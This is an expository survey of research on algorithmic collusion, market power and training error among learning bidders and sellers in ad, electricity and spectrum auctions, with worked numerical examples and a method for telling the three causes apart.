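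Among the equilibria that meet this condition, the benchmark gives the seller the least revenue, yet most advertisers in the simulations bid below even this benchmark. They also bid less than their values under the truthful VCG rule.

Better-informed bidding programs allocated the slots more efficiently but brought the seller less revenue. Given enough information, the neural networks raised less revenue than the Q-learners, and Q-learners with more informative starting estimates also raised less. The comparison among Q-learners is better evidence about the effect of information, because the neural networks also differ from the Q-learners in algorithm design. In another version of the paper, Decarolis and colleagues describe the seller's gain from less detailed data as substantial and persistent, and point out that it gives advertising platforms a reason to withhold data.

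In first-price auctions for a single item, seeing what would have won tends to push bids up, because a losing bidder learns the lowest bid that would have beaten its rival. With several slots, a bidder can learn from the same information that a lower bid would keep its place, or that a cheaper slot would earn it more. This may be why the information helps the seller in single-item auctions and hurts it in auctions with several slots, though no single experiment compares the two. In the search simulations, allocation became efficient in every run once one bidder bid at random.

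### Tables and neural networks

Q-learning is a simple method that stores its estimates in a table, with one entry for each bid or for each combination of bid and remembered past. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) found that more powerful methods collude less easily than Q-learning among sellers who set prices. Many researchers had expected the opposite because even Q-learning can learn to collude.

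One study compared tabular Q-learning with two neural-network methods, deep Q-learning (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), as sellers in three markets. PPO adjusts the seller's strategy directly, in steps small enough to avoid sudden changes. In the simplest market, all buyers go to the cheaper seller and total demand is 1 − *p*. If neither seller has costs and both charge 0.50, each earns 0.125, while a seller that cuts its price to 0.45 earns about 0.25. In equilibrium the price falls to cost. The second market limits how much each seller can produce, and in the third the more expensive seller keeps some of the buyers.

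Tabular Q-learners charged the highest prices. Their results varied with what they could observe, and those with higher learning rates earned more than rivals with lower ones. PPO and DQN sellers generally ended closer to the competitive price, and a PPO seller facing a DQN seller was even less likely to keep prices high. When Deng and colleagues had a neural-network seller compete against an already trained tabular one, the neural network soon earned more.

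Both neural-network methods normally count later profits, so counting them makes collusion possible but not likely. The result also suggests that companies may not keep table-based programs, since a seller using one has a reason to switch. But the result comes from markets with two sellers and applies only indirectly to auctions. In the first two markets, the cheaper seller takes all the buyers, much as the highest bidder takes the item, but the sellers' prices also affect how much buyers want.

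### Programs that train apart and then meet

Most of these experiments train the bidders together, which gives them a long shared history. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues took about 1.5 million rounds to settle. Companies would more plausibly train their programs separately and then put them into a market with programs they haven't trained with, where every round costs or earns money.

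Luo and colleagues studied this situation in a pricing game between two sellers. They first trained many programs and sorted them by how much each program and its training partner earned together, and by how the program fared against an opponent chosen to take the best advantage of it. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why both measures are necessary. A player that always cooperates does well with a cooperative partner, but an opponent that always defects can exploit it. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, does just as well with a cooperative partner, and the best reply to it is to cooperate.

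In the main experiment, each seller chose a type of trained program and a rule for how fast it keeps learning. Luo and colleagues simulated these combinations against each other and looked for equilibria in the sellers' choices. This tests the objection that companies would soon drop a collusive program because it fails to maximize profit.

The objection failed when sellers had equal costs. Q-learning, UCB and language-model programs each had at least one equilibrium in which the sellers kept prices above the competitive level. But collusion among Q-learners weakened when the programs met for fewer rounds, and when they started with pessimistic estimates, as if they expected the rival to compete. It also weakened substantially when the sellers had different costs. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survives unequal costs, but the sellers in that study did not choose their algorithms.

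UCB sellers colluded more than Q-learners overall, but many of their trained programs were easy to exploit, and a Q-learner with random starting estimates was the best reply to most UCB packages. The most collusive programs may therefore not last if companies can choose freely. Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats among the trained pairs, that is, no punishments that would be profitable for the seller carrying them out. This fits the evidence from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso that sellers keep prices high without deterring each other.

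### What the program is trying to maximize

The same learning algorithm can bid very differently when given different goals. Advertisers usually give a bidding company a fixed budget and do not get unspent money back. These companies compete for clients on the return they achieve, so Bichler and colleagues also studied programs that maximize return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid.

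In a second-price auction such a bidder still does best to bid its value. In a first-price auction it bids far lower than a profit-maximizer would. An item worth 1 returns 100% at a price of 0.50 and 300% at a price of 0.25, so a low price is worth the extra risk of losing. With two bidders, values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a reserve price *r*, the equilibrium bid is

*v* / (1 + ln(*v*/*r*)).

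With a reserve of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.25, compared with 0.50 for a profit-maximizer. The first-price auction then collects about 0.18 on average, and the second-price auction about 0.34. The gap narrows as more bidders join. When Bichler and colleagues simulated three Exp3 bidders with this goal, revenue again matched the equilibrium prediction. A seller could therefore lose a large share of its revenue by switching from second-price to first-price auctions, even if no bidder colludes and the bidders are in equilibrium.

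The autobidders Paes Leme and colleagues studied, which must meet a minimum return, do the opposite and end up bidding their full value in first-price auctions. Advertisers often talk about "return on investment", and the predicted first-price bid depends heavily on whether they mean a goal to maximize or only a minimum to meet.

The ranking of the formats reverses again when bidders have budgets. Rawat simulated 100 days of 1,000 auctions each, with two or four advertisers pacing their daily budgets. A daily budget covered either all or a quarter of the expected value of the day's impressions. First-price auctions raised 9% more revenue than second-price auctions under one pacing rule and 29% more under another.

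Under the second rule, the first-price advantage was about 1,700 per day with the large budgets and only about 130 with the small ones. An advertiser on a small budget spends nearly all of it under either format, so the payment rule hardly matters. Budget size affected revenue more than any other feature, including the number of bidders.

### What advertisers actually run

Evidence on real bidding programs is thin because companies keep them secret. Rawat reports that the main advertising platforms mostly use budget-pacing controllers, which have little in common with Q-learning. Bichler and colleagues point to growing research on bandit methods for first-price bidding since the exchanges changed their rules. That research shows what engineers are developing, but not how many advertisers use these methods. Both accounts can be true because a program can pace a budget and also learn how much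 to shade its bids.

Field data cannot easily settle the question. The search advertising data that Kolumbus and Nisan cite fit no-regret learning, which is compatible with both high and low prices. Researchers also don't know what each impression was worth to the advertiser, so they can't tell whether a low bid is collusive. Some exchanges reported losing significant revenue after moving to first-price auctions, but Bichler and colleagues caution that the exchanges switched at different times, while advertising budgets and the mix of impressions were also changing.

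Three different programs could have produced such a loss: one that experiments too little, one that paces its spending to stay within a budget, and one that punishes rivals for overbidding. Rawat warns that a regulator who mistakes pacing for collusion may choose a remedy that makes things worse.

On this evidence, autobidders that pace a budget or aim for a target are the best available model of large advertising platforms, so the results on cycling and welfare apply most directly there. The results on mean-based learners fit Google's display exchange better, because bidders there find out the minimum winning bid. The finding that identical memoryless Q-learners bid low against each other is the hardest to apply to real platforms, because it depends on settings that companies have no evident reason to choose and on rivals running the same program. Collusion by programs with memory and foresight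 remains possible, but the evidence comes mainly from pricing games with two sellers.

| Feature of the learner or market | Effect on the outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counts later profits and remembers past rounds | Can sustain prices in the bidders' favour, but often does not | Moderate: proof that domination-avoiding learners cannot in one pricing market, mixed simulations of others |
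| High discount factor without memory | Lower first-price bids | Fairly strong: Bichler and colleagues and Rawat agree |
| High starting estimates | Lower first-price bids when learners experiment little | Moderate: the effect nearly vanishes with long exploration |
| Learning rate | Little effect on revenue | Moderate for auctions; in pricing, faster learners earn more |
| Rivals with different algorithms or settings | Bids usually rise to equilibrium | Fairly strong for learners without memory, weaker for others |
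| More bidders | Higher revenue | Strong: holds in all six of Rawat's experiments |
| Better information | Lower revenue in search auctions | Moderate: Decarolis and colleagues only, and one part mixes information with algorithm |
| Neural networks instead of tables | Prices closer to competitive | Limited: pricing games only |
| Separate training and short meetings | Weaker collusion, especially with unequal costs | Limited: pricing games only |
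| Maximizes return on investment | Lower revenue in first-price than in second-price auctions | Strong in theory, but few data on real advertisers' goals |
| Paces a budget | Higher revenue in first-price than in second-price auctions | Moderate: two control rules in one set of simulations |

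## Withholding and high prices in simulated electricity markets

A seller of electricity can often raise the price alone, whereas a bidder in a first-price auction cannot keep the price low by itself, because any rival that bids more takes the item. So when learning programs in a simulated electricity market end up with high prices, tacit collusion is only one possible explanation. A seller may have market power, meaning it profits from raising the price even if all its rivals offer at true cost, or the programs may have stopped improving before they found their best offers.

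### What one seller can do alone

Suppose buyers need 100 megawatts (MW) of power in one hour, whatever the price. Firm A owns two 50 MW units that each cost €20 per megawatt-hour to run. Its rival owns 40 MW that cost €20 and another 40 MW that cost €60. If both firms offer everything at cost, 140 MW are available at €20, so the price is €20 and nobody makes a profit. If A holds back one of its units, only 90 MW are available at €20. The last 10 MW have to come from the rival's €60 capacity, which raises the price to €60 for every seller. A then makes a profit of €40 on each of the 50 MW it still sells, or €2,000 for the hour.

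Buyers now pay €6,000 for the hour instead of €2,000. Of the extra €4,000, A gets €2,000, the rival gets €1,600 without doing anything, and €400 is spent running an expensive unit while a cheap one stands idle.

A can do slightly better with economic withholding, by offering its second unit at just under €60. That unit then supplies the last 10 MW, and A earns almost €40 on each of 60 MW, or nearly €2,400. With a price ceiling of €100, neither firm can gain by changing its offers alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Offers at true cost are not an equilibrium, because A earns nothing from them and can gain by withholding. Unlike in the single-item auctions, a seller cannot take the equilibrium price as the competitive one, because it is three times the price under offers at cost.

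A much higher price ceiling would leave buyers worse off. The rival has only 80 MW, so the grid operator cannot meet demand without at least 20 MW from A. Economists call a firm in this position a pivotal supplier. If the ceiling were €4,000, A could offer everything at that price, sell only those 20 MW and earn €79,600 an hour.

Prices between €60 and a ceiling of €100 need another explanation. Suppose A offers its second unit at €100, the rival does the same with its expensive unit, and they split the last 10 MW. A earns €4,400 and the rival €3,400. Either could take all 10 MW by asking a cent less, which would add nearly €400 to A's profit or nearly €200 to the rival's. They may hold off because each expects the other to retaliate, which is tacit collusion, or because their programs never learned what a slightly lower offer earns, which is a failure of training.

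### Early simulations

In *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets*, Tellidou and Bakirtzis (2007) simulated hourly auctions on a two-node grid, first with two generators and then with eight, all using a version of Q-learning. They reported tacit collusion even under competitive conditions.

Li and Tesfatsion (2009), in *Capacity Withholding in Restructured Wholesale Power Markets*, simulated five generators on a five-node grid. The generators used a learning rule modelled on how people behave in laboratory games. Demand never exceeded 90% of capacity, but a transmission line became congested around the peak hour, and the generator best placed to benefit earned the most by offering well above cost. All five earned far less when buyers responded to price. When a single generator could also hide up to 5% of its capacity, it often lost money by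 doing so, and at least one other generator nearly always gained.

### Offers on a model of the British grid

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, September 2026) is a much larger simulation, covering five kinds of power market with learning participants. Its main day-ahead market has 66 generators on a 29-node model of the British grid and uses a year of British demand data. Each generator offers power at its true cost multiplied by a number it chooses, where 1 is an honest offer. Neural networks choose these numbers and learn to raise each generator's own profit by one of two standard reinforcement learning methods. In one version all the generators share a network, and in another each has its own.

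In the British simulation, day-ahead offers settled near 1.5 times cost in all four combinations. On a 73-unit test grid and a 151-unit model of the Australian grid, offers ended between 1.07 and 1.29 times cost. Sharing one network among generators does not seem to explain the high British offers, although each update to a shared network changes every generator's offers and could in principle make them move together. Under the same learning method, offers ended at 1.50 times cost with a shared network and 1.56 with separate ones.

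Pan and colleagues then changed one generator's multiplier at a time while the others kept their learned offers. A generator did best with a multiplier between about 1.5 and 1.7, close to the one it had learned. When all 66 generators raised their multipliers to 2 together, their total profit rose. These results fit market power better than collusion. Colluding generators could each profit by changing their offers alone, but these generators had little to gain that way and had not taken the joint gain available to them.

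The generators missed the joint gain partly because it did not show up in any single generator's results. Nuclear plants, for example, are cheap to run and almost never set the price, so one that raises its offer alone changes almost nothing. The generators' random trials also stayed close to 1.5, so they rarely tried high offers at the same time.

The test varied only one multiplier, but a generator's full offer sets a price for every hour and every block of output, so the test could have missed a more complicated deviation. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the learned offers as an equilibrium or as a prediction of what real companies would do. The simulation also treats each generator as independent, whereas real companies often own several plants, which strengthens the incentive to withhold. If A's two units had separate owners, the one that asked for just under €60 would earn about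 €400, and the other would earn about €2,000 without doing anything.

In the balancing market, which adjusts output every half hour on the day of delivery, offers fell during training, ending at 1.04 times cost under one learning set-up and between 1.24 and 1.40 times cost under the other three. A generator that raised its offer there usually lost output to competitors. The settlement rule probably also keeps offers down, because generators have already sold most of their output a day ahead and gain nothing on that output if the balancing price rises.

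In the market for reserves, which pays generators to keep capacity on standby, a generator gained almost nothing by raising its offer alone, but all of them would have gained a great deal by raising their offers together. The learners captured only part of that gain. The prospect of large joint profits is therefore not enough to make independent learners collude.

### Raising demand for one's own service

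Pan and colleagues also simulated a local market in which the operator of a neighbourhood grid pays to reduce the flow on a line that is about to overload. The sellers are aggregators, companies that control many small batteries and can provide this reduction. The operator pays each accepted seller its own offer, subject to a minimum price.

The aggregators kept their price offers near the minimum but earned more by planning to charge their batteries at times that pushed the expected flow on the line above its limit, so the operator had to buy relief from them. With 24 aggregators in one of the learning set-ups, the share of periods in which the operator bought relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. With 34 aggregators, it rose from 4.9% to 15.4%. When Pan and colleagues made the operator ignore the charging that the learners had added, most of the increase and much of the learners' profit disappeared.

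*Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trick among larger generators, called "inc-dec gaming". A seller offers too much output, or offers it below cost, because it expects that full lines will prevent delivery. For example, a plant behind a full line costs €50 per megawatt-hour to run while the market price is €40. If it offered at cost, it would stay off and earn nothing. If it offers at €30 instead, it sells at €40, and when the operator asks it to stay off, it buys its output back at €30. It keeps €10 per megawatt-hour without producing anything.

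The aggregators' low price offers were partly a training error. In two of the simulated grids, a single aggregator would have earned more by asking about 3.2 times the minimum price. But a small increase made the operator switch to cheaper sellers, so profit fell before rising at higher prices. Programs that improve by small steps went back to lower prices when profit first fell, so training errors can keep prices low as well as high.

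### Testing for tacit collusion

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to separate collusion from market power directly in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. In their simulation, four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW sell power on a seven-node grid. The market has 18 versions, which vary in whether power lines have limits, how high demand is, and how much the generators' costs differ. Total demand is between 66 and 96 MW, so when the lines have no limits, the operator could meet it without any one of the four generators.

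Limits on transmission lines can make a plant pivotal, however much spare capacity exists elsewhere. If a town needs 60 MW and the line into it carries 40, it depends on a plant inside the town for the other 20. Consistent with this, simulated prices were modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much further above it with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

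Each generator used a neural network to choose how steeply its offer price rose with output. The network's inputs were the generator's own past offers, output and profit and the prices at every node, but never its rivals' offers. Costs and demand stayed the same throughout 100,000 rounds of training. The learners were not fully independent, because the part of the program that evaluated offers during training could use information about the whole market, which competing companies would not share.

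Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of the 18 cases for closer testing because prices were stable, the generators had not simply moved to the highest offer allowed, and at least one generator could gain immediately by changing its offer. All three cases had line limits. Since they picked the most suspicious cases, the share that looked collusive can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be.

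In one test, a generator had to abandon its learned strategy and make its most profitable offer in every round, given its rivals' latest offers. With low demand and large cost differences, the other three generators cut their offers for a while, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and then raised them again. Calvano and colleagues had reported the same pattern of punishment and recovery among sellers setting shop prices. With low demand and medium cost differences, only two of the three rivals responded, but that was enough to make the deviation unattractive. With medium demand and large cost differences, the rivals hardly reacted, and the deviating generator kept its gain.

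In another test, the four generators took turns making their most profitable offers, starting from the learned ones. In the two low-demand cases, the first changes were profitable, but profits then fell below the learned level as rivals responded. Profits did not follow this pattern in the medium-demand case. The researchers concluded that the low-demand cases were consistent with tacit collusion and that market power from line limits explained the medium-demand case.

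The remaining test weakens that conclusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the generators with almost no memory and almost no concern for future profit, which should make collusion much harder and bring offers down. Punishment disappeared in the two low-demand cases, but offers were not systematically lower. If short-sighted generators ask for about as much as patient ones, punishment cannot be the main thing keeping prices high. They count the result as support for collusion because the punishment vanished, while accepting that line limits also help keep prices high. But their original criterion for collusion was that prices and profits would fall in this test, and by that criterion the result was evidence against it.

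Forcing a deviation also has a weakness as a test for punishment. In the pricing experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, sellers cut their prices after a rival raised its price, much as they did after it undercut them. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou forced generators only towards their most profitable offers, so their results can't show whether the rivals were punishing competition or would have reacted to any disturbance.

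### Profit curves that flatten too early

Researchers often treat a simulated market as finished once profits stop changing. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. In a real market, a power plant's offer sets a price for each successive block of output. Market rules forbid prices that fall as output rises or exceed a cap. The raw prices from a neural network often break these rules, so programmers sort them into order, clip them at the limits, or replace them with the nearest valid offer.

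Repairing a network's offers by clipping or sorting them obscures how its raw outputs affected profit. With a price cap of 1,000, clipping turns raw prices of 1,100 and 1,500 into the same offer. Both earn the same profit, so the network gets no feedback that would move its price down. Sorting turns both (50, 30) and (30, 50) into (30, 50), and with ten different step prices, about 3.6 million orderings produce the same offer. The network therefore gets no information about which output set which step.

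Xu and colleagues tested this with one learning generator facing a rival whose offers never changed, so they could calculate the highest possible profit in each of the day's 96 periods. With each of the three repairs, the generator's profit rose quickly and then levelled off between 31% and 33% below the maximum. No repaired version came within 10% of the maximum over 1,000 simulated days. Anyone looking only at the profit curves would have concluded that the generator had learned to bid well.

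Two of the repairs, sorting and clipping, also left offers for large parts of the plant's output stuck at the price cap. In a market full of such programs, this would look like economic withholding, even though the generator earned less from these offers than it could have.

The researchers' alternative is to have the network produce only positive price increases and add them up, so that the prices rise automatically. If *s* is the running total of the increases, the price of a step is

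cap × (1 − *e*^(−*s*)).

With a cap of 1,000 and running totals of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, the prices are about 20, 30 and 58. The price always stays below the cap, and different running totals always give different prices. This version came within 3.3% of the maximum profit. Part of the improvement may come from its freedom to choose the widths of its steps, since the repaired versions had ten steps of equal width.

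Xu and colleagues then measured exploitability in a market with ten generators on a 39-node grid. After training all ten together, they froze nine and turned off their random exploration. They retrained the tenth with the same algorithm and compared its old and new profits on the same demand. They repeated this for every generator. Six gained nothing, the largest gain was 1.266% of the generator's profit, and the average was about 0.20%.

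These figures are probably too low, because retraining is itself a learning process and can miss the best strategy. For the six generators with no gain, the retrained strategy earned less than the original, and the researchers recorded the gain as zero. One of them lost 2.7%, although it could have matched its old profit by changing nothing, so retraining fell short by more than the largest gain it found. Prices can also be high when exploitability is low. In the example, when A withholds at just under €60, neither firm can gain much by changing its strategy, yet buyers pay three times the cost.

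### Batteries that hold back

Batteries buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, which narrows the gap between those prices. In another of Pan and colleagues' simulations, 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries traded with one another. A single household gained about €1.13 a day by charging around noon and discharging in the evening. As more households did the same, the noon price rose and the evening price fell. The schedule lost money once about 210 to 240 households followed it.

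An owner of many batteries can raise the price and its own profit by selling less. Suppose an owner has stored 100 MWh at a cost of €20 per MWh, and the evening price is €80 minus €0.40 for every MWh that batteries sell. If the owner sells everything, the price is €40 and the profit on the energy sold is €2,000. If it sells only 75 MWh, the price is €50 and that profit is €2,250. With two owners of 50 MWh each, selling less no longer raises profit. If one sells 40 MWh while the other sells all 50, the price rises to €44, but the first owner's profit drops from €1,000 to €960.

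Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, simulated a trading platform for households with solar panels and batteries. Each battery owner's neural network learned with full knowledge of how the platform set prices. When owners took account of their effect on prices, they sold less in the evening, and the community's bill for trading with the outside grid was about 6% higher than when they ignored it. Splitting the batteries among three owners removed most of the difference. Letting owners see past prices more than doubled the cost of their market power, though it improved the outcome when they ignored their effect on prices.

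The researchers also checked that no owner could gain much by changing its strategy alone, so the withholding here is an equilibrium and needs no collusion. Using the platform cut the yearly electricity bill of a household without a battery by about 40%, and strategic selling reduced that saving by about 8%, or some three percentage points of the bill.

*Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar result for large batteries. The study modelled 48 identical batteries with a combined power of 2,400 MW and divided them in ten ways, from one owner with all 48 to 48 owners with one each. A single owner charged and discharged more slowly than a planner who wanted to keep fuel costs low, which kept the price swings large. As the number of owners grew, both storage revenue and fuel savings approached the planner's level.

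Brock and colleagues used learning to calculate equilibria, so their result is weak evidence of what rival programs would learn on their own. All the owners started from the planner's strategy and stayed identical throughout training. Checks on the results supported an equilibrium when ownership was concentrated but were inconclusive when it was spread out. The model also leaves out transmission line limits, and adding them could only create other kinds of market power.

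The evidence suggests a different cause for programs that learn on their own. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated a few companies running batteries with simple learning programs that used only past prices and their own profits. The programs quickly made decisions that looked collusive. *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an earlier conference summary, describes companies that each run a fleet of household batteries by Q-learning, with no information about their competitors.

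In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin argue that the apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than clever strategy. This resembles the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found, in which learners experiment too little to notice that a different choice would earn more. It also fits the results of Abada and Lambin's attempts to correct the market. According to the earlier summary, adding a player that aimed to maximize social welfare hardly changed the outcome, but a regulated participant that guided the programs while they were learning improved it. In *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, Zhang (2023) later tested a welfare-maximizing player in the same model and also found that it did not help enough.

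### Learned bidding in live power markets

The battery models would matter more if real battery owners already withheld power. Brock and colleagues report that Ma, Zheng and others examined past storage bids in California in 2025 and concluded that operators there may already be price-makers, with bids large enough to move the price. This is evidence about market power in storage, but it does not show that learning programs placed the bids.

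Withholding by batteries is also hard to prove. A grid operator can use the price of gas to estimate what a gas plant should charge. For a battery, the cost of selling now is the profit given up by not selling later, so it depends on the owner's forecast of future prices. An owner who asks for a high price may be withholding, or may expect an even higher price later.

There are few documented cases of learned bidding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou write that market participants increasingly experiment with it, but give no figures. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2023) describes using reinforcement learning to decide when a battery should buy and sell, and includes a test on a real system. This differs greatly from a market in which every seller learns, because a single battery in a large market has little effect on prices and most of its rivals do not adapt to it.

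Collusion may also be weaker in live markets because companies train their programs separately, as the pricing game of Luo and colleagues suggests. But market power does not depend on programs having trained together. A program that learned only from past data could still learn that its own plant affects the price, and would then have the same reason to withhold as a human trader.

### Telling the three causes apart

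Researchers can tell whether high prices in a simulated market come from market power, tacit collusion or training error by checking how much a generator could gain from changing its bids, first in a single round and then over many rounds.

1. Test the learning program on a problem with a known answer, as Xu and colleagues did with a rival whose offers never change. If the program ends 30% short of the best possible profit there, its prices in a larger market are not evidence of anything else.

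2. Calculate two prices for the same market. One is the price if everyone offers at true cost. The other is the price in the equilibrium of a single round, which researchers often look for by letting generators take turns making their best offers. The gap between them measures market power. Some markets have several such equilibria, so the second price may be a range. As a check, removing line limits or splitting up the largest owner should bring the price down.

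3. If the learned price is higher than that, fix every rival's current offer and find the best offer for each generator in one round. If nobody can gain, the generators are in another equilibrium of a single round, and market power explains the price.

4. If somebody can gain, give that generator many rounds against rivals that have stopped learning but still follow their learned strategies, including any punishments. The search should start from the generator's own strategy, so that the result cannot come out worse, and should use more than one method. If the generator still gains, the original price was a training error. If the rivals' reactions wipe out the gain, the price fits tacit collusion.

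5. Retrain the generators without memory or concern for future profit. If collusion was holding the price up, it should fall towards the equilibrium of a single round. Forcing one generator to raise its offer, as well as to lower it, helps to show whether the rivals are punishing undercutting or merely returning to their usual offers.

In the example with a ceiling of €100, the price is €20 when firms offer at cost and about €60 in the equilibrium of a single round. A learned price of €60 would reflect market power. At a learned price of €100, A can earn nearly €400 more in one hour by offering a cent lower. If the rival responds by offering its expensive unit at €60 from then on, A's profit falls from €4,400 an hour to less than €2,400, and the prospect of that loss could sustain the price. If the rival's program keeps offering at €100 whatever A does, A can gain nearly €400 every hour by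 undercutting, and the price stays up only because A's program has not learned that undercutting is more profitable.

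## Spectrum auctions, where bidders learn before the sale

National spectrum auctions come only once every few years, whereas a program that sells power in New England's real-time market gets a new result every five minutes. The rules also often change from one spectrum auction to the next. Between its 700 MHz and 600 MHz auctions, for example, Canada changed its limits on how bidders could alter their demand, and between its 3500 MHz and 3800 MHz auctions it added a cap on how much each bidder could win in a region. A learning agent can't improve by trial and error in such a market. It has to train in simulated auctions and arrive with a finished strategy, which may respond to other bids but no longer learns from them.

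The rivals in those simulations are usually programs that learn alongside the agent, so it learns to do well against those particular rivals. This matters little in two-player games such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy from one equilibrium does just as well against a rival playing any other. But auctions can have many equilibria, and a bidder that expects one may do badly against a rival that expects another. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point to the cooperative card game Hanabi, where programs that train together can reach near-perfect scores yet fail to get a single point with partners from other training runs. Rival telecom companies would also train their agents separately, as the sellers did in Luo and colleagues' pricing game.

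### How a clock auction sells several licences

When a government has several similar licences for the same area, it can sell them as one product with one price. In each round the auctioneer announces a price for every product, and each bidder says how many licences of each it wants. If bidders want more licences of a product than are available, the auctioneer reveals the total demand, raises the price by perhaps 5% to 20%, and starts another round. The auction ends when no product has excess demand. Each bidder then gets the licences it last asked for, at the final prices.

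Under the activity rule, every licence is worth a number of points, and the points a bidder asks for can't rise from one round to the next, so a bidder can't hide its interest and jump in late. The auctioneer also refuses any reduction that would push demand for a product below supply. As a result, a bidder that tries to swap two licences of one product for one of another may be allowed to drop only one, and may then lack the points for the licence it wanted.

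### Demand reduction

Suppose two identical licences are for sale, and the price per licence starts at 1 and rises by 1 each round. Company A values each licence at 10, and company B values each at 8. If each asks for two licences as long as the price is below its value, B drops out at 8. A pays 16 for licences worth 20 to it and earns 4. If each company asks for only one licence in the first round, demand equals supply and the auction ends at a price of 1. A then earns 9, B earns 7, and the seller collects 2 instead of 16.

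Economists call this demand reduction, and it is the buyers' version of withholding by power sellers. It also wastes value, because B ends up with a licence that A values more. The companies don't need an agreement to sustain it, because if A asked for two licences, B could keep asking for one until the price reached 8, and A would earn 4 instead of 9. d'Eon and colleagues cite a 2006 proof by Riedel and Wolfstetter that ending the auction in the first round is an equilibrium in one auction format. The proof assumes a single product, tiny price steps and bidders who know each other's values.

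How well each company does depends on what the other expects. The table shows what happens when each company sticks to one plan, asking for one or two licences until the price reaches its value.

| A asks for | B asks for | Final price | A's profit | B's profit | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | two | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| one | one | 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| one | two | 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
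| two | one | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

When A asks for one licence and B for two, B tries to drop both at 8, but the auctioneer lets it drop only one.

Suppose A's agent trained with rivals that split the licences. If B fights for both, A's agent earns 2 instead of the 4 it could have earned by fighting, and the activity rule stops it from bidding for two again. A safer plan for A is to ask for two in the first round and look at the total demand. If the total is three, B has asked for one, and A can drop to one in the next round and earn 8. But if each company waits for the other to drop to one, the price keeps rising.

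Demand reduction can be profitable even against a rival that isn't trying to split the licences. If B values its first licence at 8 but a second at only 3, it drops to one licence when the price reaches 3. If A asks for one licence throughout, the auction ends there and A earns 7, compared with 4 if it bids for both until B drops out.

Zeroual, Akian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions*, calculated the best strategy against straightforward bidders, which in every round ask for the number of blocks that would earn them most if the auction ended at once. They modeled France's 2020 sale of 5G spectrum, with 11 identical blocks. A bidder using the strategy starts from a probability distribution for its rivals' values and uses the total demand in each round to decide whether to keep or reduce its own demand. In one set of simulations, this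 bidder earned 94% to 95% of what it would have earned if it had known its rivals' values, while a straightforward bidder earned about 88%.

Zeroual and colleagues also prove, under some conditions on the distribution, that the expected profit does not fall if rivals ask for fewer blocks than straightforward bidders would. The guarantee does not cover rivals that ask for more blocks than that. The strategy is therefore fairly safe to prepare in advance, since it works without rivals following the same plan. When all bidders use it, they reduce demand and the auction ends sooner. A company would also need a good idea of how its rivals' values are distributed, and telecom companies keep their values secret.

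Bidders that prepare from the same information can split licences without communicating. In *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints*, Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux (2023) simulated four bidders competing for 11 licences in an older format, where each licence has its own rising price. The bidders knew each other's values and budgets. When all four used the same method to forecast the final prices, they divided the licences at close to the minimum price and earned 10.8 each on average, but 28% of the licences went unsold.

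This outcome was easy to exploit. When one bidder switched to a program that searches through possible continuations of the auction, its profit doubled to 21.5, because the others had cut their demand in the first round and could not raise it again. When all four bidders used the search program, they paid 1.6 times as much per licence as the four forecasters, but still much less than bidders using the other methods tested, and every licence was sold.

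The search program also reduced its demand when that was more profitable. With two licences worth 10 each to both bidders, it competed for both when the rival's budget was below 5 and took only one when the budget was higher. Taking both licences earns about 12 against a rival with a budget of 4, but only about 8 against a rival with a budget of 6, which is less than the 10 from taking one licence almost for free.

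### Training bidders on a simplified auction

d'Eon and colleagues trained learning agents to study clock auctions rather than to bid in them. Companies could use the results to prepare a playbook for their human bidders, and governments could use them to compare rules. A faithful simulation would be far too large, though. Pacaud and colleagues estimate that even a simplified model of Italy's 2018 5G sale, in which five companies competed for 12 licences over 171 rounds, could unfold in at least 10 to the power of 2,470 ways.

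d'Eon and colleagues therefore recommend starting with two or three products and few bidders, and setting prices so that an auction lasts no more than ten rounds. They keep the bidders' values private and different, since auctions between fully informed bidders often ended in a single round. They also forbid bids that could only do worse than dropping out, so that auctions can't go on for ever. Simply capping the number of rounds, with a large loss for everyone at the cap, turned out badly. Weak bidders threatened to keep bidding until the cap, and stronger ones gave up a licence to stop them.

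The case study has two bidders, one full licence that opens at $12 million, and four partial licences that each cover 60% of its bandwidth and open at $7 million. The game starts midway through a sale, after both bidders have asked for three partial licences for two rounds. This has raised the price of each to $7.72 million, or about $12.9 million for the bandwidth of a full licence. Each bidder can stay or try to swap two partial licences for the full one.

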